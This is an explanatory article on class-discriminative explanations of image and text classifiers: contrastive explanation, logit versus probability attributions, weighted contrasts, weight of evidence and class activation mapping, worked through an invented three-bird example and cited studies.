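# Class-discriminative explanations: does the evidence highlighted for a prediction separate that class from the alternatives?

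## What it means for an explanation to separate one class from the others

A class-discriminative explanation of a classifier's prediction gives evidence that separates the predicted class from the other classes the classifier could have chosen. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or product reviews, into a fixed list of classes. Explanations of its predictions usually highlight some pixels or words, which the reader takes as the reason for the prediction. But the same pixels or words may have counted just as much for another class. For example, a patch of blue plumage supports the label "blue grosbeak", but also the label of every other blue bird. Highlighting the patch therefore does little to explain why the classifier chose grosbeak over another blue bird.

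The classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for every class, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. The odds between two classes, meaning the ratio of their probabilities, depend only on the difference between their logits. If the logit for grosbeak exceeds the logit for sparrow by 2, grosbeak is about 7.4 times as probable as sparrow, whatever the logits of the other classes.

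An attribution assigns each part of the input (a pixel, a region, a word) a number for how much it contributed to a chosen output, most often the logit of one class. A saliency map is an attribution drawn over an image as a heatmap. The target class is the class being explained, normally the predicted one, though most methods can produce an attribution for any class. The rival class is the alternative that the target is explained against. Parts of the input that count for the target are evidence, and parts that count against it are counter-evidence.

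Faithfulness is a separate requirement from class discrimination, and an explanation may meet either one without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can look convincing without being faithful, so inspecting it by eye is a poor check. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that when a heatmap highlights an unexpected region, the viewer cannot tell whether the model or the explanation method went wrong. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method and found that one in three offered only anecdotal evidence for it. Their list of twelve qualities of a good explanation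 separates faithfulness, which they call correctness, from contrastivity, which is how well an explanation discriminates between its target and other targets.

### Three birds and three features

An invented linear classifier has three classes: blue grosbeak, grandala (a bright blue Himalayan bird) and goldfinch. It uses three features, each with the value 1 in the example photograph: a blue body, wing bars, and a branch under the bird. Each class has its own weight for each feature, and its logit is the sum of those weights. A feature's attribution for a class is exactly its weight for that class, so every attribution is faithful.

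| | Blue body | Wing bars | Branch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue grosbeak (target) | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Grandala | 2.8 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Goldfinch | −1.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Grosbeak minus grandala | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Grosbeak minus goldfinch | 4.0 | −0.2 | 0 | 3.8 |

Softmax gives the grosbeak a probability of 88%, the grandala 10% and the goldfinch 2%. An explanation of the grosbeak's logit accurately ranks the blue body first, with 3.0 of the 4.5 points. But the body also adds 2.8 to the grandala's logit, so it multiplies the odds of grosbeak against grandala by only 1.2, while the wing bars multiply them by 7.4. The order reverses against the goldfinch, where the body multiplies the odds by about 55 and the wing bars slightly lower them. No single ranking of the features therefore suits both comparisons. The branch supplies a ninth of the grosbeak's logit,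 but erasing it from the photograph would not change any of the probabilities.

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, describe the general problem in terms of sets. Suppose a class's discriminative features are all those with a positive gradient, meaning that a small increase in the feature would raise the class's score. These sets can overlap between classes, so a gradient attribution "reveals support, but not necessarily specificity". The researchers therefore aim to keep only the features in the target class's set that are not also in a rival's.

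With the birds, this works well for one rival at a time. Taking away the grandala's features (body and branch) leaves the wing bars, and taking away the goldfinch's (wing bars and branch) leaves the body. Taking away both leaves nothing at all, although the classifier is 88% sure of the grosbeak. The grosbeak wins because it alone scores well on both body and wing bars, and a rule that admits only exclusive features misses that. Evidence in a classifier comes in amounts, which is a reason to subtract contributions instead of crossing features off a list. (The CASE method itself only approximates the set, by a softer operation on the gradients.)

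### Four properties under one name

Researchers use "class-discriminative" and its near-synonyms for at least four properties, and an explanation can have one of them while lacking another.

One sense is localisation, which means that in a picture with several objects, the map for a class falls on the object of that class. If a photograph shows a grosbeak perched on a bicycle, the map for "grosbeak" should cover the bird and the map for "bicycle" the bicycle. The paper that introduced Grad-CAM, a widely used heatmap method, includes localisation in its definition of class-discriminative. A common test is the pointing game, which Dembinsky and colleagues describe as checking whether the most highly attributed parts of the input fall inside a region marked in advance, such as a box around the object. A map for "grosbeak" that covers the whole bird passes this test. But if the map for "grandala",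 another blue bird, also covers the whole bird, the two maps separate birds from bicycles without separating the two kinds of bird.

The reverse also happens. Suppose that most training photographs of grandalas showed them on bare rock, so that the branch had a weight of −2.5 for that class instead of the 0.5 in the table. The branch would then favour the grosbeak over the grandala by 3.0, more than the wing bars do, and a faithful explanation of that comparison would highlight the branch. That explanation would fail the pointing game because the branch is outside the bird. Because models do pick up such accidental correlations, Dembinsky and colleagues treat agreement with human-drawn regions as a measure of plausibility. They count agreement with known evidence as a test of faithfulness only when the construction of the data determines what the evidence must be.

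Class sensitivity is a different property, which means that the explanation changes when someone asks about a different class for the same input. Dembinsky and colleagues define class-discriminative explanations this way, and Nauta and colleagues call the property target sensitivity. Many popular methods perform poorly on it. In an example from Williamson and colleagues, the Grad-CAM maps for a model's two most probable classes highlight nearly the same regions of the image.

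However, an explanation can change with the class without explaining the prediction. For example, a method could shift its heatmap ten pixels to the right for each successive class. A lack of change is also not always the method's fault. In the bird example, the exact attributions for grosbeak and grandala both put the blue body first because the classifier relies on it for both. Whether the two explanations look alike depends partly on what is displayed. The top feature is the same for both classes, but the full set of signed numbers shows the wing bars going from 1.0 to −1.0. Williamson and colleagues allow for similar classes when they say that maps for "airplane" and "barbell" should differ more than maps for "terrier" and "poodle", but nobody can say how much more without knowing what the model uses.

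An explanation can also contrast the target class with one specific alternative. The evidence must then favour the target over that alternative, as the wing bars favour the grosbeak over the grandala. Contrastive explanations are meant to have this property. Separate maps for the two classes do not establish it unless someone compares how much evidence each map shows.

The remaining property is that a person who sees only the evidence can name the class. Tests measure this by showing people a few highlighted words and asking them to guess the classifier's answer. Nauta and colleagues list a closely related property, target discriminativeness, which is whether the class is predictable from the explanation. Evidence can favour the target over a rival without letting a reader name the target. In the bird example, wing bars are the best evidence for grosbeak against grandala, but on wing bars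 alone the logits are 1.0 for grosbeak, −1.0 for grandala and 1.2 for goldfinch, so even the classifier would predict goldfinch.

A reader can also identify the predicted class when the highlighted evidence barely separates it from an alternative. A North American birdwatcher who is shown the blue body may well answer "blue grosbeak", even though this evidence favours the grosbeak over the grandala by only 0.2, because a birdwatcher who has never heard of a grandala won't consider it. Jacovi and Goldberg give a related, invented example from text, in which a long and mixed review of a book holder calls it nice, sturdy, a little too expensive and rather big. One explanation highlights only the word "nice". Readers can tell that the prediction was "positive", but the highlight doesn't show how the complaints about price and size affected it, or whether other words decided it.

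### Why people explain against a rival

The idea that an explanation depends on an alternative is older than its use in machine learning. The philosopher Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, starts by observing that a cause may explain an event to one person and not to another. An Indian peasant may explain a famine by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization may explain it by the government's failure to stock food. Both are causes, but the peasant is asking why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, and the official is asking why there is one in India rather than in other countries. Philosophers now use Lipton's terms for the two parts of such a question, calling the event that happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil".

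According to Lipton, a good answer cites something that caused the fact and has no counterpart in the case of the foil. If Johnson took steroids and won a race, the steroids explain why he beat Christie only if Christie took none. Likewise, the blue body in the bird example doesn't explain why the prediction was one class rather than the other, because both classes have it. Lipton compares the method to a controlled experiment, in which researchers look for a cause among the differences between a case where the effect occurs and a similar case where it does not.

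A classifier makes two of the questions Lipton leaves open easier to answer. The first is what to do when several differences pull in opposite directions, as they usually do in life. In a linear model the contributions add up, so 4.0 for the body and −0.2 for the wing bars give the grosbeak a lead of 3.8 over the goldfinch. The second is what to compare when there is only one actual case. Lipton's account works best with two, such as two runners or two countries, but the question of why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell involves only one. A single photograph with a single label seems to offer only one as well, but the classifier computes a logit for every class on that photograph, so the rival's logit is available for comparison.

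Naming a specific foil makes a why-question easier to answer. To ask simply why Johnson won is to ask what would have been different had he lost, and there are too many ways to lose a race for that to have a clear answer. Asking why Johnson won rather than Christie narrows the question and sets aside everything the two runners had in common. Lipton's most practical example is a car that belches black smoke. A complete explanation of the smoke would include many things the engine needs in order to run, and an owner who removed one of them might end up with a car that did not start. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally is far more likely to reveal the fault. Someone debugging a classifier that keeps mistaking grosbeaks for grandalas has the same problem as the car's owner, because blue plumage is a cause of the answer "grosbeak" but identifying it does not help resolve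 the confusion.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science for computer scientists. The first of its four main findings is that explanations are contrastive. "Why P?" means "Why P rather than Q?", even when the speaker leaves out Q, the foil. In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well.

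Contrastive answers are also shorter. Miller imagines a program that classifies small creatures by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. Being a beetle takes more than six legs, so a complete explanation of the label "beetle" has to go through all the features. To explain why the label is "beetle" rather than "spider", six legs are enough. (They would be no use against "fly".)

Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber reject the idea that all why-questions have a hidden foil. They hold that people often ask about a plain fact out of curiosity and want to see the unbroken chain of causes behind it, and that contrastive questions typically arise when something unexpected has happened. This literature therefore gives good grounds for thinking that a person surprised by a prediction wants a contrast, but it does not show that attributing a single logit is wrong. Someone who is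 merely curious about what the classifier responds to in grosbeaks gets a correct and useful answer from the 3.0 for the blue body.

Subtracting logits gives only part of a full contrastive explanation in the philosophers' sense. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (McAreavey and Liu, 2023) sets out a formal definition that Miller proposed after the review. Under this definition, an explanation pairs the values of some variables that helped to cause the fact with different values of the same variables that would have helped to cause the foil. For the beetle, the pair would be six legs and eight legs. The difference between two logits identifies what in the photograph favours the grosbeak, but not what a grandala would have had in its place.

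### Choosing the rival

Applying this argument to a classifier requires someone to choose the foil. In an example from Jacovi and Goldberg, "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" explains why Elmo drank water rather than nothing, but not why he chose it over tea. They consider the choice of foil hard in general but fairly simple in classification, where the user can name a class or the system can produce a separate explanation for each alternative. Explaining every alternative is workable for a news classifier with four topics, but a thousand classes would require 999 explanations and a rule for deciding which of them the user sees.

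Miller is less hopeful about asking the user. People tend to ask "Why X?" without naming the foil, the alternative they have in mind, and in some applications it may be infeasible to get it from them. Treating the question as "Why X rather than not X?" by default brings back the whole list of causes that the contrast was supposed to shorten. Miller suggests that a system might infer the foil from what would have been normal in the situation, or even from where the user is looking. Miller also cites Lipton's point that a sensible fact and foil have largely similar histories, against which the differences stand out, so "Why grosbeak rather than grandala?" is a better question than "Why grosbeak rather than fire engine?"

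Automatic rules for choosing the alternatives tend to select classes similar to the target. A system can take the runner-up, which is the class with the next highest probability on that input, or the classes that the model most often confuses with the target. Williamson and colleagues find the latter from a table of the model's errors on held-out data. The two rules can disagree because the runner-up depends on a single input, while the table averages errors over many.

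Searching for the smallest change to the input that would alter the prediction produces a counterfactual explanation. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) distinguishes this from a contrastive explanation and notes that people often conflate the two. The distinction blurs in a task with two classes, because any change of prediction leads to the only alternative, but it is clear in the example with three birds. Deleting the wing bars leaves the grosbeak just ahead of the grandala, by 3.5 to 3.3. Deleting the blue body lowers the grosbeak's score to 1.5, and the goldfinch wins with 1.7. The only single deletion that changes the prediction therefore leads to the class that had been the least probable, and it doesn't explain why the grosbeak originally scored higher than the runner-up, the grandala.

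None of these procedures accounts for what the person asking had in mind. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* argues that the foil should come from the decision-maker's reasoning, since a contrast is meant to fill a gap in that reasoning. Suppose a student has mistaken the bird in the photograph for a goldfinch. The student needs to hear about the blue body, but an explanation against the runner-up, the grandala, would point to the wing bars, which this classifier weights slightly in favour of the goldfinch.

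## Choosing whether to explain a class's score, its probability or its lead over a rival

An attribution divides one number among the parts of the input, and whoever produces it must choose that number: the target class's logit, its probability, or the difference between its logit and a named rival's. The logit is a common default. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the main attribution methods and explain the class's logit whenever there are more than two classes. Sometimes the choice isn't deliberate, because classifiers built with the PyTorch library usually output logits and leave softmax to a later step. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, point out that popular explanation tools therefore often apply methods designed for probabilities to logits.

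### Logits can change without changing any prediction

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged even when that amount varies from photograph to photograph, and Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that this makes the gradient of a single logit arbitrary. Write zₜ(x) for the logit of class t on photograph x, and let g(x) be any function of the photograph. If every logit increases by g(x), the probability of class t becomes

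exp(zₜ + g) / Σ exp(zₛ + g) = exp(g) exp(zₜ) / (exp(g) Σ exp(zₛ)) = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zₛ)

where the sums run over all classes s. The factor exp(g) cancels, so every probability stays the same on every photograph. The gradient of the logit, however, changes from ∇zₜ to ∇zₜ + ∇g. (The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which lists how fast a quantity rises as each part of the input increases.) Since g can be any function, the extra term can put almost any pattern on the map.

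In the three-bird example, suppose we add five times the branch feature to all three logits. They rise from 4.5, 2.3 and 0.7 to 9.5, 7.3 and 5.7, and the grosbeak's probability is still 88%. But the branch now makes the largest contribution to the grosbeak's logit, 5.5 compared with 3.0 for the blue body. This explanation accurately describes the logit, but the branch has no influence on the classification, because the differences between the logits are unchanged and the branch still contributes 0 to each.

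In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) modified VGG19, a 19-layer image classifier trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. To every logit they added ten times the summed activity at the top-left position of the network's last pooling layer. They then ran Grad-CAM, which builds its heatmap from the activity of a late layer. When they used the logit as the output, the heatmap for "soccer ball" moved from the ball to the top-left corner of the picture, and the heatmap for "maze" moved there from the lines drawn on the grass. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change.

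Further training would not remove the alteration, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities, which the added quantity does not change. Lerma and Lucas suggest that an attacker could alter a published model this way to undermine confidence in it, and that users would find the change hard to notice. Their demonstration uses a few images and a deliberate alteration, so it gives no estimate of how often ordinary training has a similar effect.

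Tests of explanations can have the same weakness. A common test deletes the pixels a map ranks highest and records how far the class's output falls. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the fall in probability or accuracy, because the logit may fall due to something all the classes share.

### Why logit maps usually look sensible

Although the gradient of a logit can be arbitrary, in ordinary networks it often traces the object. Srinivas and Fleuret argue that this happens because a classifier contains an implicit model of what photographs look like. Suppose that exp(zₜ(x)) / Z is the probability density of photograph x occurring together with class t, where Z is a constant that makes the total equal 1. Calculating the probability of each class given the photograph then gives the softmax formula, so this interpretation fits any softmax classifier. If all classes are equally common, the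 gradient of the logit is also the gradient of log p(x | t), which describes how typical the photograph is of class t. A map of the grosbeak's logit then shows which small changes would make the picture more like a typical grosbeak picture.

Ordinary training does not force this implicit model to resemble real photographs. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesised that the gradients look sensible when it does. They tested this by training an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and adding a penalty that pulled the implicit model towards the real data. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%, but the gradients became more structured and explanatory. Making the match worse had the opposite effect. They conjecture that ordinary training produces some of this match unintentionally.

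A sensible-looking map may still have little to do with the choice between classes. Every logit is the sum of a term for its own class and a term that all classes share:

zₜ = log pₜ + log Σ exp(zₛ)

Srinivas and Fleuret interpret the shared term as a measure of how likely the photograph is, whatever its class. In the bird example, the grosbeak logit has a gradient of 3.0 for the blue body, of which 2.90 comes from the shared term and 0.10 from the log of the grosbeak's probability. A map of that logit would outline a blue bird well but give very little indication of which kind of blue bird it was.

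### The gradient of a probability is a weighted contrast

Explaining the probability instead of the logit removes whatever all the classes share. The derivation needs only the derivative of softmax, which Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out in full. A small rise in the target's own logit increases its probability at the rate pₜ(1 − pₜ). A small rise in the logit of a rival s decreases it at the rate pₜpₛ. Combining these effects for all the logits gives

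∇pₜ = pₜ(1 − pₜ) ∇zₜ − pₜ Σ pₛ ∇zₛ

where the sum now runs over the rivals only. Taking pₜ(1 − pₜ) outside a bracket leaves each rival with the weight wₛ = pₛ / (1 − pₜ), which is its share of the probability that the target does not have:

∇pₜ = pₜ(1 − pₜ) [∇zₜ − Σ wₛ ∇zₛ]

The bracket is Wang and Wang's weighted contrast. The factor in front of it is the same for every part of the input, so it changes the strength of a heatmap but not its pattern. Because the weights sum to 1, any g added to all the logits cancels inside the bracket.

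In the bird example, the grosbeak's rivals share about 12% of the probability, split 0.832 to the grandala and 0.168 to the goldfinch. The weighted contrast for the blue body is therefore 3.0 − (0.832 × 2.8 − 0.168 × 1.0), or 0.84. The same calculation gives 1.63 for the wing bars and 0 for the branch, so the wing bars replace the blue body as the main evidence.

The weighted contrast is also exactly the gradient of log(pₜ / (1 − pₜ)), the log-odds of the target against all its rivals combined. The logit difference is similarly the log-odds of the target against one rival.

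Implementing the change usually means starting the gradient calculation from the probability rather than the logit. Wang and Wang show that this works for several methods besides the plain gradient, including Grad-CAM, provided that the programmer drops Grad-CAM's last step, which sets negative values to zero. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, found that some methods need more adjustment. When they removed the absolute values from one method, FullGrad, its maps were negative everywhere, and they had to rescale them to see any contrast. They also note that people had computed gradients from probabilities long before 2022, and they value Wang and Wang's work for showing what the calculation means.

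### Subtracting the average rival, the top rival or a weighted mixture

Wang and Wang compare their weighting with two simpler schemes from earlier work. One subtracts the unweighted average of all rivals, and the other subtracts only the most probable rival. The bird example shows how much the attributions depend on this choice. The last column gives the branch's attribution after adding five times the branch's value to every logit.

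| What is explained | Blue body | Wing bars | Branch | Branch after the addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosbeak's logit | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Minus the average rival | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Minus the top rival (grandala) | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minus the weighted rivals | 0.84 | 1.63 | 0 | 0 |

All three subtractions remove the branch. Subtracting the plain average still ranks the blue body first, because the average gives the goldfinch, with a probability of 2%, the same weight as the grandala, with 10%. This problem worsens with more classes. On CUB-200, which has photographs of 200 kinds of birds, each rival makes up only 1/199 of the average. Wang and Wang, and Eriksson and colleagues, found that subtracting this average left the Grad-CAM maps almost unchanged. That result also suggests that the classifier's 200 logits had no large quantity in common, since the subtraction would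 have removed it and changed the maps.

Subtracting the top rival gives mirror-image maps for the two most probable classes, because each is the other's top rival. A comparison of two classes should produce mirror images, since anything that favours one class over the other counts equally against the other. Wang and Wang nevertheless consider this a defect, because the maps contain no information about the third class. In one of their photographs, the bird's head counted for both the most probable class, groove-billed ani, and the third, shiny cowbird. The weighted contrast showed that it counted more for the cowbird, which the contrast with the top rival missed.

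A weighted mixture is also harder to interpret. It gives the blue body a value of 0.84, which matches neither its value against the grandala (0.2) nor its value against the goldfinch (4.0). The weights also depend on the photograph. Deleting the wing bars would raise the grandala's weight from 0.83 to 0.98, so the mixture describes small changes to the picture better than large ones. In this linear example, the blue body's value against any one rival stays the same whatever else is deleted.

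### The evidence from bird photographs

One of Wang and Wang's examples shows how explaining the logit can mislead. A classifier gave a photograph a probability of 0.221 for black-footed albatross and 0.731 for northern fulmar, a similar seabird. Blurring the areas that count against a class should raise that class's probability. But when the researchers blurred the areas that ordinary Grad-CAM marked as negative for the albatross, its probability fell below 0.05. Blurring the areas that the weighted contrast marked as negative raised it to 0.835.

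Eriksson and colleagues repeated the larger experiment behind this example on CUB-200 with a VGG-16 network. They used only photographs whose second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. For each of the two leading classes, they kept either the positive or the negative regions of its Grad-CAM map and blurred the rest, changing the same number of pixels for both versions of the map. They then measured the class's relative probability, which is its share of the two classes' combined probability.

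| | Original photograph | Logit map, positive regions kept | Logit map, negative regions kept | Weighted contrast, positive regions kept | Weighted contrast, negative regions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable class | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.428 | 0.858 | 0.271 |
| Second class | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.402 | 0.759 | 0.199 |

The difference is clearest for the second class. Keeping the positive regions of its logit map raised its relative probability from 0.288 to 0.461, but keeping the negative regions, which are supposed to count against the class, also raised it, to 0.402. Part of both increases probably comes from the blurring itself, which can push an uncertain pair of classes towards even odds. With the weighted contrast, the positive regions gave 0.759 and the negative regions 0.199.

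These figures are close to the original ones, but Eriksson and colleagues point out that the measure favours the weighted contrast by construction. The measure scores maps by their effect on probabilities, and the weighted contrast is the gradient of a probability. The experiment confirms that the mathematics still holds for crude changes such as blurring half a photograph, but it does not show whether people learn more from the resulting maps.

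The reproduction's heatmaps did not look like the originals. Wang and Wang had reported that ordinary maps have much larger positive than negative areas, but in the reproduction, the negative areas of ordinary Grad-CAM maps were much larger in every photograph selected. Eriksson and colleagues suspect that the two teams drew the maps differently, but they could not check because the original paper did not describe its procedure. Another experiment changed every pixel slightly in the direction of the gradient. Eriksson and colleagues found a mistake in its equation and learned from Wang and Wang that the changes had been three times as large as reported. After correcting both, they reproduced the original result. Changes based on the weighted contrast raised the target's probability and the classifier's accuracy, while those based on the logit's gradient raised the logit.

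The advantage also shrinks when the classifier's confidence is high. On photographs where the second class had a probability below 0.1, the top class had an original probability of 0.985. Keeping the positive regions left it at 0.981 with the logit and 0.979 with the weighted contrast. Eriksson and colleagues explain that many improbable rivals often then share the remaining probability, and their attributions largely cancel out when averaged. This makes the weighted contrast nearly the same as the logit map.

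### The case against explaining the probability

High confidence also makes the gradient of the probability very small. The factor pₜ(1 − pₜ) is 0.10 when the target has a probability of 88%, and 0.001 at 99.9%. This does not change the ranking of the parts within one photograph, but it makes the values hard to compare between photographs, and rounding errors can eventually exceed the values themselves. For this reason Lerma and Lucas, who generally favour probabilities, suggest that Grad-CAM may do better with logits. They also tried the log of the probability, which replaces the factor with 1 − pₜ, and saw little difference in most of their maps, as expected when only the scale changes. Computing the bracket directly avoids the problem because it leaves out the small factor.

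Another objection is that a probability depends on which other classes the classifier has. If the grandala were not on the list, the goldfinch would be the only rival, and the weighted contrast would change from 0.84 to 4.0 for the blue body and from 1.63 to −0.2 for the wing bars, even though the photograph and the grosbeak's logit would stay the same. This dependence is correct for someone asking why the classifier chose grosbeak from its list, but unwelcome to someone who wants to know what the classifier responds to in grosbeaks or where the bird is in the picture. Wang and Wang conclude that logits are better for locating objects and probabilities for contrasting classes.

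The better choice also varies by method. For *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) trained networks to give a chosen answer whenever a picture contained a planted pattern, then checked whether nine attribution methods found the pattern. Grad-CAM and its relative FullGrad did better when they explained probabilities. Methods that add up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one, such as Integrated Gradients, did better with logits. For methods based on the gradient at the picture itself, results varied between datasets.

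Lerma and Lucas advised the reverse. They recommended logits for Grad-CAM and probabilities for path methods, because adding up gradients along a path avoids the vanishing factor. Yang and colleagues measured performance, while Lerma and Lucas argued mainly from the mathematics, so the benchmark deserves more weight for tasks like its own. But a planted pattern is evidence for only one class, so the benchmark does not test how a method handles evidence that two classes share, such as blue plumage. The choice between logit and probability should matter most for this shared evidence. Yang and colleagues also found that the gap between the two outputs narrowed as the number of classes grew.

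### Weight of evidence

Statisticians could measure how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another long before saliency maps existed. I. J. Good (1985), in *Weight of Evidence*, traces the method to Alan Turing's codebreaking in 1941. The weight of evidence for a hypothesis h against an alternative h′ is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the evidence if h is true and its probability if h′ is true. Suppose a loaded die shows a six one third of the time. A six is then twice as likely from the loaded die as from a fair one, so each six adds log 2 to the case that the die is loaded. Every other result is four fifths as likely and adds log 0.8, which is negative.

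Good summarises the basic property as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". For a classifier choosing between a target t and a rival r, it becomes

log p(t | x) / p(r | x) = log p(t) / p(r) + log p(x | t) / p(x | r)

The left side is the logit difference. The first term on the right depends only on how common the two classes are, and the last is the weight of evidence from the photograph. If both classes are equally common, the weight of evidence equals the logit difference, and also equals the difference between the two log-densities in Srinivas and Fleuret's implicit model. If they are not, part of the lead comes from how common the classes are, and no highlighted region could properly account for that part. For example, a classifier trained on nine grosbeaks for every grandala could give the grosbeak a lead of log 9, or about 2.2, before using any evidence from the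 photograph, which is as large as the grosbeak's entire lead in the bird example.

Good also gives a reason to measure evidence by log-odds rather than by changes in probability. A rise from 1/2 to 3/4 and a rise from 3/4 to 1 are both increases of 1/4, but the first triples the odds, while the second makes a likely hypothesis certain. Likewise, when an attribution divides up a probability, equal shares can represent very different amounts of evidence.

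Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, turned weight of evidence into a method for explaining classifiers. They divide the input into groups of features, such as regions of an image or related symptoms, and give each group a weight for the target class against the rival. These weights add up to the total weight of evidence. The explanation shows the prior log-odds separately because people tend to neglect how common each class was to begin with. Each group's weight depends on the groups before it, so if two groups carry much the same information, the first can receive most of the credit. The method also needs estimates of how probable the features are within each class, which an ordinary classifier does not supply directly. In interviews with ten machine-learning practitioners, most used the tool successfully to answer questions,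 although some struggled with the idea of a prior probability.

*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that replaces an image classifier's final layer with a weight-of-evidence model, so that a user can propose a class and see which visual concepts count for or against it. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) uses weight of evidence to evaluate explanations from other methods. It compares each class with all the others combined to keep the calculations simple, but the formula works with any alternative.

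### Choosing and reporting the rival

When the user has a particular alternative in mind, the logit difference against that class shows most directly why the model preferred its prediction. This comparison matters most when the classifier is wrong. Eriksson and colleagues note that comparing the predicted class with the correct one is useful even when the classifier was certain. The weighted contrast is poorly suited to such cases, because it gives almost no weight to a correct class with almost no probability.

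When there is no named alternative, comparing a class with all the others is reasonable only if there are few of them. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give the example of one disease compared with a hundred thousand others, which is too many. They propose ruling classes out in steps. An explanation might first show why the illness is viral rather than bacterial, and then why it is this virus rather than another.

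*Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) derives such steps for images from the classifier's confusions. The method runs the classifier on its training images, lists the most probable classes for each image, and groups classes that often appear together. These groups can differ from a human classification. For example, screwdrivers and syringes are far apart in WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts, but close together in the classifier's confusions because they look alike. For a photograph whose most probable classes were cello, violin, acoustic guitar, electric guitar and banjo, the method first contrasted cello and violin with the other three, which showed where in the picture the evidence for each group lay. It then contrasted cello with violin and highlighted the bottom of the instrument's body for the cello.

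In one study, 120 students had to match heatmaps to a pair of easily confused labels. Those with machine-learning experience were right 83% of the time with Xie and colleagues' maps and 45% of the time with separate maps for each class. First-year students were right 75% and 40% of the time. This shows the benefit of contrasting similar classes, but not of grouping them, because the study did not include the same subtraction without groups. An automatic test did include it, and the grouped version scored better. However, that test counted only rivals from the same group, which is the comparison the grouped maps were designed for.

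A rival can also be a set of examples. *DiffCAM* (2025) compares an image with a reference group, which may contain all the other classes, one class, or selected images, even ones with the same label as the target. Someone could then ask what distinguishes one grosbeak photograph from other grosbeak photographs.

Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to its assumptions, which researchers should report with the heatmap. For a class-discriminative explanation, researchers should name the output explained, the rival and how it was chosen, and give the probabilities of both classes. If the explanation averages over several rivals, they should list the weights. They should also state whether the map shows counter-evidence or sets negative values to zero. For the bird photograph, a caption could read: "Blue grosbeak (88%) against grandala (10%), the runner-up. Logit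 difference 2.2: wing bars +2.0, blue body +0.2, branch 0."

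## Image methods that respond to the class and image methods that do not

Heatmap methods are meant to trace the output for a chosen class back to the pixels, but several popular methods produce maps that hardly depend on the class. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows heatmaps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" in the same photograph of a dog, and the two look essentially the same. On its own, the husky map could pass for a reasonable explanation. Rudin therefore objects to demonstrating a method only on the correct class, since maps that are identical for every class would look just as convincing, even if the classifier were always wrong.

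Whether two classes get different maps depends on how the method computes them. Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM stop at a late layer of the network and combine its feature maps using weights specific to the target class. Other methods work back through the layers to the pixels. Some of these change how gradients are computed to get a cleaner picture, which can make the map no longer depend on the class.

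### Class activation mapping

A convolutional network slides small filters over a picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how closely each part of the picture matches the filter's pattern. Filters in early layers respond to edges and colours, and filters in late layers respond to larger patterns such as parts of objects.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM) for networks with a simple ending. Such a network averages each feature map of the last convolutional layer into one number, and every class's logit is a weighted sum of those numbers. Write Aₖ(i) for the value of feature map k at position i, N for the number of positions, and wₖₜ for the weight of feature map k in the logit of class t. Then

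zₜ = Σₖ wₖₜ × (1/N) Σᵢ Aₖ(i) = (1/N) Σᵢ [Σₖ wₖₜ Aₖ(i)]

The second form only changes the order of the sums. Its bracket contains one number for each position, and those numbers are the class activation map. The average of the map is therefore exactly the logit. (Zhou and colleagues add up the positions instead of averaging them, so their maps sum to the logit.)

The three-bird classifier can serve as an example if each of its features becomes a feature map. Suppose the photograph has four positions: head, wing, belly and branch. The "blue" map is 0.4 on the head, 0.3 on the wing and 0.3 on the belly. The "wing bars" map is 1 on the wing, and the "branch" map is 1 on the branch. Each map adds up to 1, so the logits are the same as before.

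| | Head | Wing | Belly | Branch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue grosbeak | 1.20 | 1.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 4.5 |
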